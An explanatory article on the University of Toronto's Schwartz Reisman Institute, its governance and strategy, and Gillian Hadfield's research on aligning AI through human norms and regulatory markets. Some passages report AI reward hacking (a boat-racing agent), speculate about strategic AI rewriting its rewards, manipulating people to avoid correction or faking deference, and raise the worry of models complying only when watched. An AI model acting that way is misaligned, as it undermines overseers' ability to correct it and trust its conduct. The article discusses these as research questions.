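# The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto: AI alignment, AI governance and AI ethics in one institute

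## The institute, its founding promises and what would count as joint work

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society is a centre for interdisciplinary research within the University of Toronto. Its members study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other powerful technologies affect people, and how laws and institutions might direct those technologies. The university founded it in 2019 with money from two Canadian entrepreneurs, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, and chose Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management, as its first director. The institute's *Who We Are* page now lists David Lie, a computer security researcher, as director, and two AI safety researchers, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, as holders of its endowed chairs.

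The Schwartz Reisman Institute's community has grown to more than 180 researchers from over 65 faculties and departments and 28 disciplines, according to its *Research* page. Some of them work on the danger that AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Others work on discrimination, privacy and rights. In the wider field these two groups often keep to themselves, with their own conferences and funders. The institute hosts both, and its stated mission is to integrate research "across traditional boundaries", so it is a good place to find out whether sharing an institute gets them to work together.

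### The gift and the Council of Deans

The university announced the gift of C$100 million, then the largest donation in its history, on 25 March 2019. According to the University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019), the money would help construct a 750,000-square-foot complex in downtown Toronto and support the launch of the institute. The announcement gives no split between the two, and neither does Basken's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019), which reports that the money would "build and staff" the complex. Most of the announcement concerns the buildings, start-up companies and Toronto's standing as a centre of technology, so the headline sum is a poor guide to what the institute had to spend on research. The university promised the institute a chair for the director, new fellowships,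 a research fund, a major international conference and a regular programme of talks and workshops.

The plans for the complex showed two towers. The smaller one, of 12 storeys, would house the institute and the Vector Institute, a centre for research on machine learning. The larger would hold laboratories for regenerative medicine and genetics. Schwartz and Reisman broke ground with university leaders on 12 November 2019, according to the University of Toronto's *University breaks ground on the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Centre*. The university's *Founding Donors* page dates the completion of the first tower to 2023. By then the gift was no longer the university's largest, as the university's *Endowment Report 2020–2021* (2021) lists $250 million from the Temerty Foundation for the faculty of medicine.

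People at the launch expected the institute to bring technology together with the humanities and law. The university's president, Meric Gertler, told The Varsity, the student newspaper, that students from those fields would have a place in the new centre. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies present-day AI, hoped for a place "where deep learning disrupts the humanities", according to the newspaper's *U of T receives $100 million donation for innovation advancement* (2019). In the University of Toronto announcement, Hadfield named digital surveillance law, autonomous weapons and the effect of intelligent machines on human beings as topics. Nobody the university or the newspaper quoted that day mentioned human extinction or losing control over AI.

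A Council of Deans oversees the institute. Under the terms of reference in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021), the university's president appoints the council's members, and the council appoints the director and approves the strategy and the budget. It meets twice a year. It first met in 2019, as the Steering Committee, to approve Hadfield's appointment. In 2020–21 the members were eight faculty deans (arts and science, engineering, information, law, management, medicine, public health and social work), the heads of the university's Mississauga and Scarborough campuses, the provost and the vice-president for research. The vice-president who runs the university's fundraising attended as a guest. The institute was also setting up an advisory committee of industry leaders and outside experts.

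Neither donor had a seat on the council, but the gift agreement contained numerical targets, and the institute included them in its measures of success. A council of this kind can easily see whether each faculty has a share in the institute, but it is harder for it to see whether researchers on extinction risk ever talk to researchers on discrimination. Both may belong to the same department, and the terms of reference don't direct the deans to check.

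### Two kinds of research

Catastrophic-risk research is work on AI causing human extinction, loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers try to find out, for instance, whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to measure dangerous abilities before a company releases a system. Much of this falls under alignment, which means making an AI system act as the people it affects would want it to. According to his Schwartz Reisman Institute profile, which is typical of the area, Duvenaud works on evaluating AI systems, reducing catastrophic risks from future ones, and the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. AI ethics research covers the harms and injustices of AI in use, including those involving bias, privacy, labour, rights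 and accountability. A researcher might test whether a hiring program turns down qualified women more often than qualified men, or ask who should be held responsible for a wrong decision when an official merely followed a computer's advice. Both kinds of research inform AI governance, which is the laws, institutions and practices by which societies direct and limit the development and use of AI.

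The two have grown apart partly because they rely on different evidence. An ethics researcher can usually point to a deployed system and to people it has harmed, while a risk researcher has to reason from experiments on present models to systems that may not exist yet. Different training also contributes, since risk research draws heavily on machine learning and analytic philosophy, and ethics research has more lawyers, sociologists and historians of technology. They also disagree about priorities. Many ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that it flatters the companies by exaggerating the power of their products. Risk researchers answer that nobody can repair an extinction afterwards, so the work has to come first, even if the probability is low. Much of the disagreement is about how likely such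 a disaster is and how soon it could come. Some of it is about whether work on present harms also helps with later ones. If learning to audit a lending program also teaches a regulator how to audit a far more capable system, the two sides have less to disagree about than they think. Joint work could settle whether present work helps in this way, or at least test it.

### The 2021–24 plan

The institute adopted its first strategic plan in June 2021 (a second covers 2025–28). Two questions guide the plan. The first is how to build the technical, legal and regulatory infrastructure that would keep AI responsible and aligned with human goals, ethics and values. The second is how to stop existing law from accidentally or unnecessarily blocking useful AI. On the first, the institute asked why manufacturers must fit seatbelts in cars while nobody requires fairness checks in algorithms, and why civil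 engineers need a licence but machine-learning engineers do not. On the second, it pointed to health-data rules that predate the digital era and make it harder to pool records that could improve diagnosis. It attributed both problems to a legal system that was built for the manufacturing economy of the twentieth century and cannot keep up with the speed, complexity and global reach of AI.

The plan divides its subject into harm from AI and missed benefits. Harm could cover both risk and ethics, but the harms the plan describes are those of ethics research. They include tracking people by facial recognition, discrimination against vulnerable groups, misinformation on social media, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth in technology companies. The plan does not list extinction or loss of control among them.

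The institute then set four objectives, each with its own measure.

- **Interdisciplinarity.** The institute had begun by appointing research leads, the professors who run its projects, from computer science, engineering, law, philosophy, biology and political science. They met regularly for several months to explain to one another how each saw the problems of AI. For its first academic conference the institute paired technical researchers with researchers from other fields to discuss a common question. The measure is the yearly number of publications and grants that are interdisciplinary in their method or in the make-up of the team.
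- **Field-building.** The institute wanted to start new fields as well as support old ones. It named computational ethics, cooperative AI (the study of how AI systems can work together with people and with each other) and the evolution of collective intelligence. A survey of peers would count the new research areas over five to seven years.
- **Regulatory innovation.** Here the aim was new forms of regulation, among them markets in which private firms certify and audit AI under public oversight. The institute would count the schemes of its own inspiration that governments, companies or civil society organisations adopted or piloted.
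- **AI for social good.** This objective concerned uses that commercial investors neglect, such as public health, climate and access to justice, and help for low- and middle-income countries and for Indigenous and migrant populations. The measure is again the number of schemes adopted or piloted, restricted to those that serve social good.

The field-building objective offered the most natural opening for joint work. The institute's list of possible new areas included the structure of human normative systems, meaning how a group decides which acts are acceptable and gets its members to comply. Researchers need to understand these systems whether they worry about uncontrollable machines or unfair ones. The social-good objective is closer to the concerns of ethics research. None of the four objectives was to bring alignment and ethics researchers together.

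An appendix to the plan nonetheless suggests that the institute saw itself as a neighbour of both. It names 14 comparable institutes whose work complements its own. The institute was forming partnerships with several of them. The list includes the AI Now Institute at New York University, known for its studies of labour, surveillance and corporate power, and Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute. From the risk side, it includes the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. The institute listed all 14 together, unsorted, and did not mention that some of them disagree sharply about what matters most in AI.

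### What the gift agreement counted

The agreement with the donors set targets for output, money and attendance, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute reproduced in another appendix to the plan.

| Subject | First target | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 50 papers and one book a year within three years | Apparently a rise of 35 per cent by year 10 |
| Publications co-authored by a scientist and a scholar in the humanities or social sciences | At least 10 a year | None |
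| Affiliated scholars | 25 at the start | 50 within ten years |
| Grants and other outside funding | $1 million a year by year 3 | $1.5 million a year by year 6, $2 million by year 10 |
| International conference | 300 registrants a year | 500 a year by year 5 |
| New courses | One a year | None |
| International speakers | Six a year, with an average audience of 100 | None |
| Local events | 50 a year, with an average audience of 50 | None |

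These targets mostly measure volume. The institute listed its conference target under regulatory innovation, but 500 registrations would not show that any government had changed a rule. The funding target favours the sciences because, as the institute itself pointed out, grants in the humanities and social sciences tend to be much smaller. The target for affiliated scholars now looks modest beside a community of more than 180, if both figures refer to the same kind of affiliation.

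Only the co-authorship target concerns collaboration. Under it, a fifth of each year's papers should have co-authors from both the sciences and the humanities or social sciences. That is a reasonable goal, but the division between those fields is not the same as the division between risk and ethics.

In an invented example, a computer scientist and a sociologist study a shopping app. The computer scientist writes software that compares the data the app collects with the data its privacy policy mentions, and finds that the app sends users' locations to advertisers without telling the users. The sociologist interviews 40 users and finds that hardly any of them knew. They publish together, and their paper counts towards the ten. The paper may be excellent, but it is entirely about privacy, and nobody who works on catastrophic risk took part. Fifty such papers in a year would be five times the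 target and still leave the two kinds of research as separate as before.

A different team might pair a computer scientist who studies discrimination in lending software with another who studies whether AI systems can deceive their overseers. They might test whether a single method of inspecting a model's inner workings can expose both discrimination and deception. Their paper would join risk and ethics, but it would not add to the ten because both authors are scientists.

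When the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced the plan, its example of interdisciplinary work was the partnership of Lisa Austin and David Lie, who combine legal and technical views of privacy, consent and data-sharing. This example resembles the shopping-app paper. It is the kind of collaboration that the gift agreement rewards, and its subjects belong to AI ethics.

### The test for joint work

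The gift targets don't measure whether an activity brought risk and ethics together, but three facts are enough to judge this: who took part, whether they worked on the same question, and what they produced together. These facts place the activity at one of three levels.

The lowest level is a shared platform, where the institute supplies the room, the money or the audience, and people from both kinds of research use it separately. For example, a seminar series with a talk on extinction in October and one on police use of facial recognition in November is a shared platform, even if the same people attend both. A shared platform becomes a pair of parallel programmes when it turns into a standing arrangement, with separate people, questions and outputs under one host and one source of funds.

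A shared discussion requires more, because people from both sides have to address the same question and respond to each other. They might debate whether a single licensing law could deal with both biased systems and uncontrollable ones. Such a discussion can change minds, but it may produce nothing beyond a recording.

Joint scholarship is a publication or project that addresses both catastrophic risk and ethics and is produced by researchers from both fields. A paper on biased hiring software that mentions extinction in one sentence of its introduction does not qualify, even if researchers from both fields wrote it. A survey of all the dangers of AI also does not qualify if only risk researchers wrote it.

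This standard is stricter than what the institute promised. It promised to bring disciplines together, and it could fully keep that promise with two parallel programmes, each interdisciplinary. Separate programmes may even be the sensible choice where the questions have little in common. The standard is still fair for an institute that set out to cross traditional boundaries and counted organisations from both camps among its peers.

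Researchers have to be classified by their published work rather than their department, since a computer scientist may spend a whole career on fairness and a philosopher on extinction. One person may also do both kinds of research. Karina Vold, a philosopher and research lead, runs a laboratory whose projects include AI safety and alignment as well as algorithmic bias in Canada, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Two such projects in one laboratory are more closely connected than two talks in a seminar series, but they become joint scholarship only if people from both kinds of research bring the two subjects into the same piece of work.

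## Gillian Hadfield's account of alignment as learning human norms

Hadfield brought the study of human normative systems to Toronto, and was publishing on it before the institute opened. In 2021 the institute listed it among the fields it might start. Her argument begins with the fact that nobody can write down in advance everything a machine should and should not do. People can't do this for one another either, so they rely on courts, customs and the disapproval of neighbours to settle the cases nobody wrote down. Hadfield concludes that a machine can act as people want only if it can find out what the people around it accept, and if it counts their likely disapproval against an action.

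### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Engineers often train an AI system with a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation. The system learns to get a high score, even when that differs from what the engineers want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to earn many points by circling around the targets without finishing the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such failures to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

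Nobody can write a complete employment contract, one that states the pay or penalty for every action in every circumstance. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop. The paper matches the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards. Lawyers and engineers cannot think of every contingency, and both stop when further thought would take too much effort. A court cannot enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify, much as an engineer cannot use a reward that no known training method can teach. Lawyers and engineers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

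Economists point out that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can get better teaching. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward a quick arrival, but they can hardly measure how well the car makes room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed may make the car less cooperative, so a weaker one could make it drive better.

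The paper argues that there is more to learn from law, and its main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase stands in its path. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the straight path takes 10 seconds per box and the path around the vase takes 12. In an hour, the robot can move 360 boxes by the straight path or 300 by the longer one. If each box earns one point, the robot gains 60 points that hour by breaking the vase, so it breaks it. An engineer who foresaw the vase could subtract 100 points for breaking it, but would also need a penalty for every cable, pet and wet floor.

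A human worker hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around the vase, because courts and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name with other employers, or feel ashamed. She can predict this even if she has never seen the vase before, and so can her employer, which is why both were willing to sign a contract that leaves so much out.

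Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming the community's norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the setting. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but people may care very much if the vase is sacred and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The robot needs the worker's ability to predict how the community would judge the act, whatever its norms are.

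To avoid breaking the vase, the robot must care about the community's judgement as well as predict it. People care partly because others can punish them and partly because they have internalized that punishment as guilt and shame. The paper proposes an equivalent for machines, in which training attaches a loss to any action that the machine predicts its community would call wrongful.

A worker who fears only dismissal can break the vase when nobody is looking, and a machine might likewise obey only while someone watches it. In theory, the proposal avoids this because the loss depends on how people *would* judge the act, whether or not anyone sees it. The paper leaves engineers to work out whether training can instil such a loss or would instead instil a fear of getting caught. This is close to the central question for research on catastrophic risk.

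The paper is relevant to both kinds of research. It calls bias in algorithms an alignment problem, since an employer wants a hiring program to sort applicants by ability and not by gender or race, and the program's reward doesn't capture this. It puts the problem of building a machine that lets people switch it off in the same class. The paper also discusses what it calls strongly strategic AI, meaning systems that might rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people to avoid correction. Its suggestions for these systems are admittedly speculative. One is to watch how willingly a system asks for human input, because a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction than a well aligned one. The paper notes that a strategic system could fake this by asking only where it already agrees with people.

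### Silly rules

A machine that learns norms by watching people will see many that serve no visible purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes its example from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a grill, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips the ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used nine. A machine that kept only the steps that make an arrow fly would drop most of these practices and offend the whole village. The one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, is mocked and does not socialise with the other villagers.

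The paper defines a rule as silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and important if it does. By this definition, speed limits are important and dress codes are silly. "Silly" is a technical term here, and silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The paper then uses a simulation to explain why groups would spend effort on such rules.

Each simulated group has 100 members and a fixed set of rules that all of them know. Members meet in random pairs, and each meeting falls under one rule, which may be silly or important. One member is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. An outsider, the scofflaw, chooses whether to break the rule. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation they witness as bystanders. The rest never punish. Punishers signal their type in advance, at a small cost *c*. The scofflaw breaks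 the rule unless the bystander is a punisher.

Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 otherwise, while under a silly rule the victim gains and loses nothing. If a share θ of the group are punishers, a victim can expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 from a meeting under an important rule, so membership is worthwhile only if punishers are the majority (leaving *c* aside). Members do not know θ, so each represents its belief with two counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers. It adds one to the matching count after each meeting and estimates θ as α/(α + β). Before any meeting, a member may leave for good and receive nothing from then on.

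The density *d* is the proportion of meetings that fall under silly rules. These meetings are added to the important ones, so at a density of 0.9 a member goes through ten meetings for every important one. To compare densities fairly, the paper adjusts the rate γ at which members discount the future to 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ), which keeps the total value of the important meetings the same at every density.

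If signalling has no downside, more silly rules are always better. A new member could watch 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings before deciding whether to stay. At a density of 0.9999, that is 100 meetings, with an average of only 0.01 important ones, so the member can learn whether the group enforces its rules at almost no risk.

When signalling has a cost, the result depends on how much members already know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first gave members counts of 30 and 20 in a group where θ was 0.6. Such members are already confident in the correct value, so they learn nothing new from silly rules. At a signalling cost of 0.02, the groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. This happened because, at a density of 0.9, a punisher signals ten times per important meeting and so loses 0.2, which is all that a victim can expect to gain from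 that meeting.

Then the researchers made the members less certain of their estimate by setting the counts to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single encounter with a non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, instead of 0.59 as before. A few unlucky meetings can therefore drive people out of a group that is worth staying in. Here silly rules helped, provided that signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly. About three quarters of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps (a timestep holds one important meeting per member on average), with about 50 members each. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In a last set of runs, the researchers lowered the true share of punishers to 0.4, so members did better to leave. Dense groups then broke up within a few timesteps, while sparse ones lasted longer. The researchers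 count this in favour of silly rules, because people in dense groups found out sooner that the group had stopped working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two warnings for AI from this. A machine that cannot tell silly rules from important ones will expect both to vary equally from place to place, though dress codes can change for no reason at all and rules against dangerous driving seldom do. In an emergency, when it cannot obey every rule, it will also cut corners evenly, when it ought to give up the silly rules first. I would expect ethics researchers to balk at the second piece of advice. -

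 A community may hold its rule on head coverings dearer than its speed limits, and "silly" is the outsider's word for it.

### The berry experiment

The members of those simulated groups knew every rule from the start and never had to learn how to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents learn both the rules and how to punish. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network begins with random actions and gradually repeats those that earn reward. Hadfield listed the institute among her affiliations on this paper, and most of her co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind.

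The networks control agents in a small two-dimensional world where berries of 24 colours grow. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps, and from then on each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly connect the harm with its cause. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, in which case the agent that fires loses 20 points and its target loses 35.

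The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** Nothing marks an agent that eats the poisonous berry, and firing the beam never pays.
- **Important rule.** An agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever hits a marked agent earns a net 15 points.
- **Silly rule.** The same taboo holds, and a second taboo covers a harmless berry.

Each population had 12 agents, with eight playing per 1,000-step episode. The researchers trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules. Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with either set, because punishment followed the meal much sooner than the poison's effects did. The groups with rules also earned more in total, even after subtracting losses from punishment.

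Groups with the silly rule did best in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found higher group earnings under the silly rule in the fourth (p = 0.0005), fifth (p = 0.003) and sixth (p = 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The proposed explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender broke. Once agents punish quickly and reliably, they learn faster which berries to avoid.

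The evidence for this explanation is good but uneven. Under the important rule alone, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). Under the silly rule, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The researchers also took agents out of training and put each in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more, and punished a marked agent more, than those trained with the important rule alone.

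This last test also bears on the worry that machines might obey only when observed. The agents still avoided the taboo berries when they were alone, so the habit they had learned from punishment persisted when nobody was there to punish them. This is only limited reassurance, because these simple agents had never had occasion to learn that they could break the taboo safely when alone. A more capable system could learn this.

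Köster and colleagues acknowledge several of the experiment's other limits. The environment supplied the taboos and a large reward for enforcing them, so the study cannot explain where either comes from. Twelve agents are too few to represent a human society. The advantage of the silly rule appeared in the middle of training, and the study tried only one such rule. On DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues presented the method mainly as a way to study culture, and perhaps one day to test policies such as a tax code before a government adopts them. The networks in the experiment started from nothing, so the findings may not carry over to language models, whose training data contains a vast record of human rules.

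### Values as equilibria

Hadfield presented the general theory behind these papers at an institute seminar in September 2020. She said that "values are the equilibria of a normative system", according to the institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that persists because each person does best to keep to it as long as the others do. People queue at a bus stop because they expect glares if they push in, and they glare at those who push in because they expect others to side with them. On Hadfield's account, the value of waiting one's turn is this stable pattern of conduct and enforcement.

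So asking a community's members what they prefer isn't enough to discover its values. Someone may privately think a dress code is pointless but still enforce it because everyone else does. Written rules can mislead too. A red light means stop, but a visitor who repeatedly sees drivers go through one on an empty road at night may conclude that people there accept it. Equilibria also change over time. Hadfield remarked that wearing a mask in the street broke an unwritten rule in 2019 but was sensible a year later.

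For this reason Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues against building fixed preferences or values into AI systems. She also considers static documents insufficient, including constitutions, which are written principles that developers use to train models. This criticism is stronger against lists of rules than against newer constitutions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's latest constitution relies more on judgement, which can adapt to new situations and so should in principle cope better with changing norms. A model with good judgement would still have to notice that the norms had changed, which is the subject of Hadfield's research.

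The theory has a harder problem with injustice. In a town where landlords refuse tenants from a minority, and anyone who rents to them loses friends and customers, discrimination is an equilibrium with effective enforcement. A machine that learned its values from what the town punishes would learn to turn the minority away. Machines may also slow change after people have begun to reconsider a norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on old texts, such as children's stories from 10 or 20 years ago, could prolong obsolete norms.

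Hadfield argues that machines should follow norms as they change, which answers the worry about obsolete norms but doesn't help in the town, where the unjust norm is current. Her emphasis on institutions helps somewhat more. If a court has ruled that landlords may not discriminate, a machine that recognises the court's authority has a reason to defy the neighbours. But courts have also upheld discrimination. In the abstract of *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hadfield proposes training models to justify their conduct in ways that stand up in debate, and having juries of citizens oversee what models do. These proposals would at least give excluded people a hearing, if they sit on the juries.

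Others look for a standard outside existing norms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that machines might use contractualist reasoning, which asks what rules people could agree to live under, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes such reasoning the basis of alignment. The landlords' rule would fail that test, since the minority would hardly agree to it. But somebody must decide who takes part in the imagined agreement and on what terms, which brings back some of the disputes that Hadfield hoped to avoid by studying what communities actually enforce. Her theory describes how a group's values hold together, but it doesn't by itself establish when a machine should refuse to follow them.

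### Normative competence

Hadfield says machines lack an ability she calls normative competence. *Normative Modules* (2024), from her research group, defines it as the capacity to recognise and reason about a population's norms and institutions, and the capacity and incentive to comply with them and punish violations. For example, if a care robot changed the television channel and a resident frowned, the robot would have to notice the frown, work out that it was about the channel and not the noise of its wheels, and leave the channel alone in future, including in other rooms.

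The definition also requires an AI system to enforce the rule against others. The silly-rules model offers a reason for this, since in it people judge the health of a group by watching who punishes rule-breakers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether many self-driving cars ignoring silly rules would leave human drivers less sure of the important ones. Still, few people want a care robot that scolds the residents, and this half of the definition needs a better defence than the analogy with human groups.

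A competent machine needs what Hadfield calls normative infrastructure, meaning the courts, registries and informal enforcement through which people or machines can find out what is acceptable and be held to it. The theory therefore depends on designing institutions that machines can read, as well as on building machines with that ability. Hadfield addresses the design of institutions in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), where she proposes registering models and agents and creating regulatory markets.

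*Normative Modules* (2024) places a new agent in an established community, where it must learn the community's norms and institutions. The research group has kept this approach since. Earlier researchers usually chose the norms themselves and trained agents to obey and enforce them. The agent in *Normative Modules* runs on a generative model with an added component, the normative module. This component lets it reason about classification institutions, which are bodies such as courts that declare which acts are acceptable.

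Punishment may not be necessary for learning norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that assume others are following some set of rules and infer which rules best explain their behaviour. These agents learned norms quickly and passed them on as the population changed, without sanctions. But their designers had made them willing to comply, and the paper leaves open what would motivate an agent that was not.

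### Tests on language models

Two studies from late 2026 at Johns Hopkins University, where Hadfield now works, test language models directly. Both use silly rules in their tests because a model cannot have read about a rule that the researchers invented. Neither examines whether silly rules help a group of language models, so that part of the earlier theory remains untested on them.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join a debate between two others about difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden norm, one of 48 used in the study, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the other two answered only "No response." and the newcomer lost the benefit of their reasoning.

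A newcomer that only kept a record of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a leading model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added normative modules, which rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out. One imitates the insiders' style, another first tries to state the rule in words, a third compares accepted messages with rejected ones, and a fourth models what each insider believes about the rule. All of these helped, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

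The more telling test gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced. For example, one might write everything in lower case when the actual norm was to include a smiley face. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave insiders wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers did not become more selective about what they copied. Their accuracy and their norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest language model tested, both fell by more than half with every module. The word limit itself may explain part of the drop, since one of the paper's example norms requires more than 400 words. Young children also copy pointless actions, but experiments show that they do so less when copying has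 a drawback.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the problem to a grid world with ten layouts, such as a café or a clothing shop. A newcomer has 200 steps to run its errands among six to ten agents and work out a hidden norm. Some of the 50 norms close off part of the room, while others require agents to walk round it in one direction, queue in a zigzag or take seats in a set order. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see. The newcomer then has to complete new errands using what it has learned, and succeeds only if it finishes both parts of the errand without a violation.

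| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, a small open model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands were easy, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of them if norm violations are ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol did well once it knew the norm, so its difficulty was in discovering it. The human figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but is weak evidence of how an average person would do. Newer models may well score higher.

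Models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping its distance from agents of another group as a rule. It observed 173 unpunished moves by other agents that contradicted this rule, but dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience. Training a small model on some norms raised its success on unfamiliar ones from zero to at most 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from the behaviour of others.

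The two studies differ on copying. Li and colleagues gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit and found that GPT-5.6 Sol never treated it as the norm. But they tested only eight norms that the model had already mastered, which is a much easier test than the debates.

These results matter to both kinds of research. A machine that learns a rule only by breaking it is a nuisance in a care home, but in a power station its first violation could cause a disaster. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a slower danger, that the norms and institutions people maintain will break down under the strain of agents taking over human roles. For ethics research, the content of the norms matters as much as how agents learn them. Some norms in NormGym reserve doors or seats for particular social groups, identified by the agents' shirt colours. Such a rule is arbitrary on a grid but would be segregation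 in a real café, and agents get full marks on the benchmark for following it.

Wynn and colleagues warn that models which easily adopt a group's conventions could also use them for deception and manipulation. A model that can predict what a community punishes could also predict what it would fail to notice. Neither study can detect a model that behaves well only when observed, because the insiders in the debates check every message and the red X in NormGym appears at once. Researchers could test for this by adding rooms to NormGym where no other agent can see the newcomer and no X appears, telling the newcomer so, and counting how often it still follows the norm.

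## Legal designs for AI: regulatory markets, registration and rules for agents

A machine can learn what courts and regulators accept only if they have taken a position, and Hadfield thinks existing institutions are too slow to do so for AI. Her main remedy is to let private firms do much of the regulating under government control. She and Jack Clark first released the proposal in December 2019 in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), when Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield advised the company while directing the institute. They revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) after Clark had co-founded Anthropic, so both versions come partly from inside the industry to be regulated. The institute promoted the proposal in *What are regulatory markets?* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2020) and made it a key direction of the 2021–24 plan.

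### How the market would work

A government that wants AI to be safe or fair has to turn those words into tests. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials lack the technical skill to do this quickly, so governments leave it to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where engineers who mostly work for the companies concerned write the standards. This worked well enough for steam boilers, because everybody agrees that a boiler shouldn't explode. It works much less well for discrimination, because people disagree about what is fair and the engineers don't answer to voters. The public can't easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

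In a regulatory market, the government keeps control of the goals and private firms compete to supply the methods. It has four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage.
2. It licenses several private regulators in each field, which may be businesses or non-profits. Each must show that its methods achieve the required result.
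3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company may choose its regulator and switch later, but it can't go without one. The regulator can inspect the company, set technical requirements and impose fines.
4. It audits the regulators, and suspends, restricts or withdraws the licence of any that fail to deliver the result.

Clark and Hadfield expect the prospect of profit to draw engineers and investors into regulation, as it already draws them into AI. They imagine OpenAI's safety team leaving to form a start-up that sells oversight to the whole industry.

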